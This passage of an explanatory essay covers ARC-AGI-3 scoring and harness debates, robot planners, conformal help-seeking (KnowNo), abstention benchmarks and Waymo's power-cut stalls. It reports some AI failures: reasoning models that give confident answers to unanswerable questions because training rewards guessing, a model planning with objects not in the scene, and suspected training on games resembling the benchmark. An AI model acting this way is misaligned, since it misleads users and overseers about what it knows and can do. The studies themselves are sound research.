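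| π0.5 alone | 6.9 | none |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Astra alone | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| Astra reviews each movement π0.5 proposes | 23.6 | 7.7 |
| Astra reviews four movements at a time | 25.8 | 2.8 |
| Astra studies demonstrations first, then reviews movements | 54.2 | 19.3 |

The second row shows the simple split between planner and skill, which did no better than π0.5 alone. A good subgoal doesn't help if the skill can't reach it. Success rose when Astra could inspect a proposed movement and change it before the arm moved, so the planner and the skill seem to need to interact much more closely than a list of skill names allows.

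The best result also depended on demonstrations. Before the test, Astra studied recordings of successful attempts and wrote notes and small programs for itself. One group of RoboDojo tasks has no demonstrations, so Astra had to rely on notes from the other groups. When it controlled the arms itself with those notes, its success rate was lowest on this group.

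## Games without instructions: people and machines compared

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released in March 2026. Unlike RoboDojo, it provides no demonstrations, and players have to discover each game's rules and aim by playing. There is no robot hand, so weak grasping can't explain a failure. ARC Prize also tested members of the public on the games.

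In the games introduced by *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves. The designers left out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar things, and tried to make the games unlike existing ones. They relied only on very general ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and that some things pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the controls work, and later levels combine its rules with new ones.

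### A first attempt at one game

The public game ls20 shows a top-down view of a maze containing a small block, a symbol and a box with a pattern inside. A similar pattern, turned a different way, appears in a corner of the screen, and nothing is labelled.

On a first attempt, the player might try the keys and see the block move, so the keys probably control the block. A bar at the edge of the screen shrinks as the player moves, so moves are probably limited. The box looks important, but moving the block into it achieves nothing. The player then moves onto the symbol, and the pattern in the corner makes a quarter turn. When the two patterns match, the player goes back to the box and the level ends. Until then, the player had no confirmation that the aim was to match the patterns.

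A player who runs out of moves loses one of three lives. Later levels add objects that top up the move bar and others that change the pattern's shape or colour, so a player who passed the first level by luck soon has to work out the rule. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, random moves win the first level once in 355 tries. The designers usually allowed no more than one random win in 10,000 tries, but they accepted easier first levels.

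### How a level becomes a score

The score measures how few actions a player needs. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each one. For each completed level, the score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is the human baseline. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished that level on their first encounter with the game. If it is 10, an AI that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. (The formula printed in the paper squares the 1.15 too, but the paper's text and the documentation from ARC Prize both put the maximum at 115%.)

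Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25 + 0}{15} \approx 47\%.$$

The total score is the average over all games. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. An AI that finished every level of every game just within that limit would score only 4%, so a very low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model solved almost nothing.

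### What people managed

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each game, usually out of about ten who tried it. A typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people made 342 attempts at the 25 public games and completed the whole game in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes across all the games ARC Prize tried out, not just the public ones. Participants received a fee for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved.

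OpenAI estimated from the same recordings that the average tester would score 48% under the official rule. A model that scores 60% may therefore be doing better than the average tester, even though its score is far below the "human" score of 100%.

The choice of games also favoured people. ARC Prize tried out 414 candidate games, considered only those that at least two people had fully solved, and sent the rest back to their designers. This is reasonable for a test of what people can do and machines can't, but games selected for being easy for machines would have given different results.

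### What people bring to a new game

People bring a lifetime of experience with objects to an unfamiliar game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much that experience matters. Some people played a simple platform game with ladders, hazards, a key and a door, while others played versions with the same layout and rules but altered graphics.

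Each version hid a different kind of cue. One replaced the recognisable pictures with plain coloured blocks, so a ladder no longer looked like a ladder. Others made it hard to tell objects from background, or made things of the same kind look different. Players took about two minutes with the original graphics and over 20 in the most heavily altered game.

The most general expectations turned out to be critical, such as that the world contains distinct objects and that things that look alike behave alike. ARC-AGI-3 removes the pictures of keys and ladders, but these expectations still hold in its games. People find the rules and aims new but the kind of world familiar, so a person who learns ls20 in a few minutes is still relying heavily on what they knew before.

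Prior knowledge doesn't explain how people learn a particular game's rules. Pedro Tsividis and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) and built it into a program called EMPA. The program assigns a probability to each of a set of possible rules, such as "touching a blue square removes it" or "the red shape chases the player". If two rules start out equally likely and an event occurs that is nine times as probable under the first, the first rule's probability rises from 50% to 90%.

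EMPA then uses its rules to choose its actions. It tries to make contact with objects whose effects are still uncertain, since those encounters are the most informative. Once it has a plausible set of rules, it simulates the game internally and looks for a winning sequence of moves. On 90 games in the style of old Atari titles, EMPA learned in minutes of play, about as quickly as people did. The deep-learning programs Tsividis and colleagues compared it with needed far more practice.

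EMPA did not have to find objects in an image, though, because it received a list of them and their positions. It also expressed its rules in a language designed for games of this type. The experiment is good evidence that explicit rules, tested through deliberate exploration, are enough for fast learning when a program starts with suitable concepts. It does not show where a machine would get those concepts if no one supplied them, or whether people's minds work the same way.

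### From half a per cent to 99.9 per cent

Language models did very badly at first, with the best scoring 0.37% at the benchmark's release, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April, ARC Prize lowered the human baseline from the second-best person to the median and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest under the new rules among the models tested at release, with 0.50%.

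OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports, and completed five public games that no model had beaten before. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software that feeds a model observations, manages its memory and carries out its actions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness is deliberately minimal and is the same for every company's models. It keeps the notes a model chooses to write, but not its hidden reasoning, between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning between moves and shortens long conversations by replacing older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

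The scores are percentages from the semi-private set, 55 games that ARC Prize does not publish but has to send to the developers' servers during a test.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

By policy, ARC Prize reports a single run for each setting, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance. The 99.9% is also the best of six results. The left-hand column varies much more. Effort "none" beat "low" there, perhaps because a model with its hidden reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

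### Did the harness help, or did it stop getting in the way?

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the result to the software around the model. It notes that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. On this view, choosing what to remember is part of the ability being tested. ARC Prize's human testers had to keep track of what they had tried without a notepad. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

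OpenAI had made the opposite case in July, before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so the model had to interpret the game again before every move. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. It also lost the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

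That limit was tight for these games. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only 42 screens. People take about 50 actions on the sixth level of the game vc33, so a model that received one screen per move could lose the start of that level before reaching the end, along with everything from the first five levels.

Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness retained its reasoning and used compaction, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this comparison on its own model and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra found a similar effect, so the harness clearly affects scores.

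François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted much of the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses custom-made for the games or containing knowledge of their format. He allows general settings that every customer can use, provided that anyone reporting a score also reports the settings and the cost.

An earlier experiment shows why he draws the line there. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but the model scored 0% on bp35 with or without it. The harness supplied a strategy that helped in only some games. Astra's adapter supplies no such strategy, and its scores were high across the whole semi-private set.

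OpenAI's reading therefore fits the Astra results better. The adapter let the model keep what it had already worked out, but couldn't provide information about what a symbol did or what counted as winning. A person who forgot their reasoning after every key press would do poorly too. But the sceptics are right that the 99.9% result measures the model and its memory software together, and an engineer who put Astra in a robot without that software shouldn't expect the same performance.

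They are also right that comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% is misleading, because the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that, besides preserving memory, harnesses may supply tools, organise planning and decide how often to call the model. In October, *VISTA* (2026) tested a harness built around the visual side of the games, with Opus 5 and Sol on the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps results from public games off its official leaderboard because designers can study those games in advance.

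### Exploring, remembering and inferring the aim

A machine can make progress without much idea of what a game is about. ARC Prize held a competition with a preview version in 2025. The winner, a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58% on the hidden games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes another approach, which was to explore the games systematically. The preview's rules allowed up to 96,000 steps per game, so a program could try tens of thousands of moves that led nowhere.

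Astra explored far more selectively. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Random play almost never wins these games, so blind search could not produce such results. Astra must have worked out what most objects did, and what the aim was, from a few moves.

People may have had less reason than Astra to save moves, however. ARC Prize paid them for solving games, and an extra key press took almost no effort. Astra could do a lot of reasoning before each action. It needed less interaction with the games than people did, but it cost much more. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, compared with roughly $13 per attempt for a human tester before bonuses.

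The recordings also show how Astra kept track of what it had learned. In the game s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured parts, Astra's notes listed the current lengths and the order in which to extend or shorten the parts. ARC Prize calls this an algebraic shorthand that Astra made up as it played. The notes suit the memory step better than a plain log of moves because they contain only the rules and unfinished plans.

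In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For the maze game tu93, it first wrote a route finder, then added rules for fighting guards and a model of moving patrols. Another of its programs compared predictions with what happened on the screen. This resembles EMPA's cycle of proposing a rule, testing it and planning with it. However, people designed that cycle into EMPA, while Astra built its own tools for each game. The comparison with human testers is less fair here because they could not run code.

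ARC Prize found that the strongest models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have understood the rules. It had expected machines to need more exploration than people even in games they solved. If that finding is right, most of the points these models lose come from games they have misunderstood, and better planning alone would not recover them.

Papers disagree about whether models first go wrong in understanding the rules or in perceiving the screen. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could solve the game tr87 from the same kind of input once it had a suitable harness. In November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argued that scores depend on perception rather than planning. A model typically receives the screen as rows of numbers, where it may be hard to find a shape that is obvious to a person.

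One success on one game can't rule that out. A more direct test is to keep the logic of a game and remove the picture. *DiG-bench* (2026) does this with five games that present similar puzzles as short strings of text, though its developers concede that they couldn't copy the logic exactly, because some of it depends on space. *DiG-bench* also compares how well models play with and without the rules. This comparison would be useful for all these games, because a model that fails even when given the rules has a problem other than discovering them.

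### Has the gap closed?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, describing the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That is a fair claim for these games, and it may understate the model's performance with the adapter, since people completed fewer than half of their attempts on the public games. The results are strong evidence against any claim made in March that language models could not learn an unfamiliar game by playing it.

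It is harder to tell how unfamiliar the games still were. Developers have known the format since the 2025 preview, and they can generate large numbers of similar games for training. ARC Prize has seen signs of such training with its older puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 on one, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model's training data had evidently included a lot of ARC material.

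The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The article reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness game, built from common mechanics, before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

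A player who knows the rules before the first move is recalling them, which is efficient when the guess is right but doesn't show how well the player can explore. The Witness results are consistent with training on similar games, though we can't tell from them what data Anthropic used. They also come from one private test and don't include Astra. If there was such training, the ARC scores would still have some value, since people also practise on other games, but they would be weaker evidence of how AI systems handle completely different kinds of requests.

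ARC Prize tries to limit the problem by keeping most of its games private and requiring developers not to retain them, though it acknowledges that some may leak over time. It checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private games, but its documents are inconsistent about what gap to expect. The original paper describes the private games as significantly harder, while the current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Until that is clear, it is difficult to tell from the gap alone whether a model has been overfitted to one set.

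The games are also more forgiving than a kitchen. They have fixed rules, a definite end and no time limit on each move, and a wrong move loses at most one life in a game that the player can restart. Under those conditions, touching every unknown object is a sensible way to learn. A robot chef that explored this way would learn about hot pans by touching them. ARC Prize calls the tests tightly bounded and does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

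ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out two parts of fallback reasoning. The player doesn't have to notice that a familiar routine no longer applies, because the prompt describes the task as a game and every game is new. The player also can't ask anyone for help. In ls20 it doesn't need to, since everything it has to discover is in the maze. But a robot chef would need to ask whether a customer is allergic to eggs, because it couldn't find that out by searching the kitchen.

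## Asking a person for help: kitchen robots and stalled taxis

A robot chef will ask a customer about allergies only if it first detects that this information is missing. The other steps of fallback reasoning also depend on detecting what is missing. For example, a robot that treats an order for shakshuka as an order for tomato pasta has no reason to look for similar recipes or check its plan.

### Why a model can be confident about an unfamiliar request

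An obvious place to look for doubt is the probability that a model gives its own answer. A network that chooses among options usually gives each one a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of option $i$, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose the chef can make only pasta or an omelette. On an ordinary pasta order, the raw scores might be 12 for pasta and 9 for the omelette, which gives pasta a probability of about 95%. On an order for shakshuka, they might be 2 and −1. Both dishes now fit the order badly, but pasta still gets about 95%, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, and the difference is still 3.

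An unfamiliar input can even raise a model's confidence. Suppose the network has learned to add a point to pasta's score for each tomato on the counter, and its training pictures never showed more than four. A crate of twenty would push the probability it assigns to a pasta order close to 100%. Real networks are more complicated, but their scores can also keep growing outside the range of the training data.

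Engineers can calibrate a model by adjusting its confidence so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. This calibration may not carry over to new kinds of request. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, cites a study in which adjustments fitted in one domain made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to another.

### KnowNo: ask if more than one option remains

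*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot that uses a language model as its planner should ask a person for help. In one example, someone asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has two bowls, one plastic and one metal.

The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and KnowNo reads off the probability the model gives each letter. (Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences would favour short options, since every extra word lowers a sentence's probability.) KnowNo keeps the options whose probability reaches a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person for help.

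The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to build a list of answers that will include the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the user tolerates mistakes in 15% of tasks. Engineers collect 400 example requests and label the correct step in each. The error score of an example is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct step, so a probability of 0.9 gives an error score of 0.1. They sort the 400 scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

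$$k = \lceil (400+1)(1-0.15) \rceil = \lceil 340.85 \rceil = 341.$$

If the 341st score is 0.78, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.22. For the ambiguous request, the model might give the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30. Both are above 0.22, so the robot asks which one to use. If the person had specified the plastic bowl, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.06, and the robot would go ahead without asking.

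This works because a new request from the same source as the 400 examples, ranked together with them by error score, is equally likely to take any of the 401 places. The chance that it lands in the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. If it does, the correct step has a probability of at least 0.22 and stays on the list. The robot then either does that step straight away or offers it to the person, who picks it.

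The 85% is an average over the sets of 400 examples that the engineers might have collected. About one set in a hundred would give a true rate below 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter threshold, which makes the chance of falling below 85% at most 1%. By my calculation, this would mean taking roughly the 357th score instead of the 341st.

Even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a longer task. KnowNo therefore scores each example task by its worst step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

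### What the guarantee depends on

The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate for the guarantee to hold. An overconfident model gets large error scores on the examples, which lowers the threshold, keeps more options on the list and makes the robot ask more often. But the guarantee requires new requests to resemble the examples. If none of the 400 involved an unknown dish, the robot chef might give tomato pasta 0.95 when someone orders shakshuka. Only pasta would pass the threshold, and the robot would start cooking without asking. The option "not listed here" helps only if the model gives it enough probability to pass the threshold.

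Including some unknown dishes in the examples would not fully solve this, because the guarantee covers all requests taken together. If 5% of orders were for unknown dishes, the robot could get every one of them wrong and still stay within the 15% error rate the user tolerates. The engineers could set a separate threshold for unknown dishes, but the robot would have to recognise that a dish was unknown before it could apply that threshold.

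Ren and colleagues list further conditions. The text given to the language model must describe the objects correctly, the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step, and the person must answer truthfully.

The experiments used PaLM 2-L, a Google language model from 2023. The table compares KnowNo on real robots with a robot that never asks for help and with a simpler rule that adds options to the list until their probabilities reach a chosen total.

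| Test | Method | Tasks completed correctly | Tasks in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 74% | 92% |
| | Simpler rule | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen chores | KnowNo | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler rule | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help roughly doubled success in the sorting test, but the robot asked in almost every task, partly because the researchers had deliberately withheld some of the user's preferences. With GPT-3.5 as the planner, in a kitchen test without a real robot, the help rate rose to 86%. That model tended to favour the options labelled D and E regardless of their content, and KnowNo compensated by asking for help more often.

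### Which questions are worth asking

A robot that asks about every instruction is safe but tiresome. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can tell when a question is needed, using 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions that language models drafted and people checked. One pair is about making coffee in a kitchen that has both a ceramic mug and a glass one. The clear instruction specifies the ceramic mug, and the ambiguous one just mentions a mug.

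The robot should ask about the mug because the choice is a matter of preference. Other instructions leave out something most people would already know, such as that vegetables for a salad need washing, and AmbiK counts asking about it as a mistake. It does the same when the missing detail is common knowledge about kitchen safety, such as which plate is safe in a microwave, although an unnecessary safety question seems much less harmful than a fire.

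The table gives the percentage of instructions that led to a question. LofreeCP, another conformal method, samples many answers and uses how often each one occurs.

| Method and model | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal under AmbiK's scoring | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KnowNo, Llama-2-7B | 58 | 56 | 54 | 56 |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22 | 18 | 27 | 19 |
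| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

None of these combinations asked noticeably more often when a question was needed. Ivanova and colleagues say most methods rarely asked because the models were overconfident, especially the GPT models. But overconfidence alone should not have stopped KnowNo from asking, because it sets its threshold using labelled examples (100 in this test) to correct for overconfidence.

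Differences in the set-up may explain some of the result. AmbiK's version of KnowNo gave the model four options, without "an option not listed here". It also counted a question only when more than one option remained, while a robot running the original KnowNo also asks when none remains. Something in this version clearly did not work as Ren and colleagues intended. With GPT-4, the lists included only 9% of the key words for the intended action on clear instructions, though the target was to include the right action 80% of the time.

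Asking a model whether it is certain was no more reliable. GPT-3.5 said it was uncertain on 99% of the tasks Ren and colleagues had written and on none of the tasks in AmbiK, so a user could learn little from its answers.

These models are old, and newer systems ask more sensibly. *CLEAT* (2026) trains AI agents to judge whether a question is worth asking. In a test, it asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it correctly judged whether to ask roughly 84% of the time. The instructions were written for AI agents, though, not robots.

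*OntoPlan* (2026) tests a robot planner on ten ambiguous household requests and prints the questions the planner asked. One request was to put the coffee cups in the living room back where they came from, and the planner asked where that was. When the user replied that they belonged in the kitchen, the planner reached the goal. It failed when the researchers gave it a fixed automatic reply instead, which shows that a robot can ask the right question and still need a person to answer it properly.

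### Requests that a robot should not carry out

Some requests, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, can't be carried out. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six vision-language models 6,069 requests, each with a photo of a scene. Every request called for the model to abstain, which means declining, expressing doubt or asking for clarification instead of producing a plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, abstaining on 39.0%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google designed for planning robot actions, abstained on 16.5%.

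When a requested object was missing from the photo, the models abstained 41.3% of the time on average. They did worse when several objects fitted the description, abstaining only 2.6% of the time. A model asked to move the wooden block when there were several would typically choose one and write a detailed plan for moving it. In 430 cases GPT-5.4 described an object that wasn't visible in the scene and planned to use it.

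Some of these failures would not be mistakes in a real kitchen. In 287 cases GPT-5.4 proposed searching for an object it couldn't see, which is sensible if the eggs are in a closed fridge. Some of the requests may also have been possible after all, because Yeke and colleagues generated them from another language model's descriptions of the photos, and those descriptions may have contained errors.

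When the researchers told Gemini Robotics ER that it was allowed to abstain and described when it should, its abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8% on a subset of 1,000 requests. This suggests that the model could recognise many of the problems but normally went ahead anyway. The evidence is limited, though, because the test contained no reasonable requests. A model that refused every request would have scored 100%, so the test couldn't show whether the new instructions also made the model refuse requests it should have carried out.

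*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) avoids this weakness in a test of eight language models. Each multiple-choice question appears twice, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. A model has to answer the first version and decline the second, so it can't do well by refusing everything. A similar test for robots could use the same kitchen with and without eggs.

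Derner's CATWAY decides whether to carry out a request, ask about it or refuse it. The user or operator first sets a penalty for each response to each type of request.

| Response | Clear request | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

CATWAY estimates how likely each type is and picks the response with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose a request has a 90% chance of being clear and a 10% chance of being unsafe. The expected penalty is $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ for carrying it out, $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1$ for asking, and $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$ for refusing, so the robot asks. With these penalties and only these two possibilities, it would go ahead only if the chance of a clear request were above 18/19, or about 95%.

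CATWAY estimates the chances by having a language model classify the request ten times and rate its ambiguity, feasibility and risk. Derner fitted the method on household instructions and then left it unchanged. On new household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives. Its penalty was significantly lower in all 18 household comparisons, but in only nine of 18 comparisons in two new robot settings, a factory cell and a mobile robot. It was never significantly higher.

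CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, which is encouraging, though a true failure rate of up to about 2% could produce the same result. The tests used small language models and written descriptions, so they didn't cover mistakes in seeing or moving. Classifying an instruction ten times was a poor measure of doubt on its own, because the answers often agreed. With two of the six model configurations, a version that relied only on these answers never carried out a clear instruction.

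### Reasoning training can make declining less likely

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models that reason at length are worse at recognising questions they can't answer. The study tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones. One unanswerable question gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but leaves out the dog's weight.

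The team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had built them from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where they were otherwise stronger. Giving one of them more room to reason improved its answers to answerable questions but generally did not help it abstain, and sometimes made it worse at abstaining. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

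Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards encourage guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so training favours the guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

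Later findings are largely consistent with this. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but don't express this in their answers. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six pairs of models and again found that the reasoning versions had a larger gap between answering and abstaining. These versions reasoned for at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention. Yeke and colleagues also found that more reasoning made GPT-5.4 less likely to abstain from impossible robot tasks, perhaps because it gave the model more opportunity to invent a workaround.

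Reasoning models can still be cautious. In AbstentionBench, instructions describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without making them much more likely to decline answerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) takes another approach and trains a model to give "I don't know" as an explicit answer. The equivalent for a robot would be to let it ask or refuse, and reward it for doing so when appropriate.

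### Noticing a failure after the robot has started

A kitchen robot needs to detect both unclear goals and faults during a task, since it can drop an egg even when the request is clear. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) treats these as separate abilities and tests them separately.

In 2024, Christopher Agia and colleagues at Stanford University proposed one way to detect faults, in a system called Sentinel. Many robot policies, like π0.7, predict movements in overlapping batches. If the policy keeps changing its prediction for the same moment, something is probably wrong. Sentinel raises an alarm when these changes are unusually large compared with those in successful runs.

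A policy can also do the wrong thing consistently. An arm that smoothly fetches soup instead of butter would pass this check, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to monitor whether the robot is making progress on the task. That model can make mistakes too, just as GPT-6 Astra misread a camera image as showing a mug hanging on its peg. Where possible, it is safer to measure the result directly, for example by weighing a pan to check that the egg is in it.

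### The stuck red light and San Francisco's power cut

Brachman and Levesque illustrate common sense with a driver at a traffic light that stays red. After a while, the driver concludes that the light is broken and looks for a safe way out, such as turning right. A car that only followed the rule about red lights could wait there forever.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the company halted its service and resumed it a day later.

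Some of the stalled cars got in the way of emergency services. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) describes text messages between the city's mayor and Waymo's chief executive. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor wrote that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., and at 8:24 p.m. its chief executive told him that all the reported locations were clear.

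Waymo's engineers had designed the cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But the cars occasionally sent a request to a remote worker to confirm their choice before they went. Waymo says the power cut caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog and delayed the answers. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

A small calculation shows how this can happen to a system that normally works well. Suppose a fleet of 600 cars each needs one answer an hour, and each answer takes a worker 30 seconds. On average, five workers are busy, so a team of ten seems generous. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. If 300 cars ask at almost the same time, the last one waits about 15 minutes. By then it may have blocked other cars, which may need help in turn. (These are not Waymo's numbers.)

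The power cut may also have disrupted the connection between the cars and the workers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo mainly cites the spike in requests, so it is unclear how much the networks contributed. When nobody answers, a robot that depends on remote help needs something safer to do than stop in the middle of a junction.

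According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, some of the taxis were also blocking others, so workers might have had to move them in a particular order. That is hard to do if the system handles each car's request separately.

### Waymo's defence and what it changed

Waymo stresses that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day. This is good evidence that the cars could usually handle a dark traffic light, but it doesn't show how often they failed. If 1% of crossings had ended in a stall, for example, about 70 cars would have been stuck, enough to cause serious trouble.

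Conditions were also hard for everyone. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions and that the city's emergency department advised people to stay at home. Asking for confirmation was a reasonable precaution, since a wrong guess at a dark junction can cause a collision. But the confirmation process, which the company says it set up during its early deployment, had suited a few cars and had become a bottleneck for a much larger fleet.

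During the outage, Waymo instructed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It later announced a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so they should need less confirmation at each dark junction. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the update was meant to help the cars handle such failures better.

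Critics want regulation as well as a software update. Cyprus Mail quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who thinks the federal government should ensure that backup remote operations exist for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. This is sensible because an earthquake could cut power and phone service while blocking roads.

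### When every machine has the same question

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that a person will answer whenever the robot asks. This is reasonable for one robot in one kitchen, but much less so for thousands of machines that share the same software and the same few helpers, because anything that confuses one is likely to confuse the others. If a cooking video made shakshuka popular overnight, a thousand kitchen robots might ask about it at once at dinner time.

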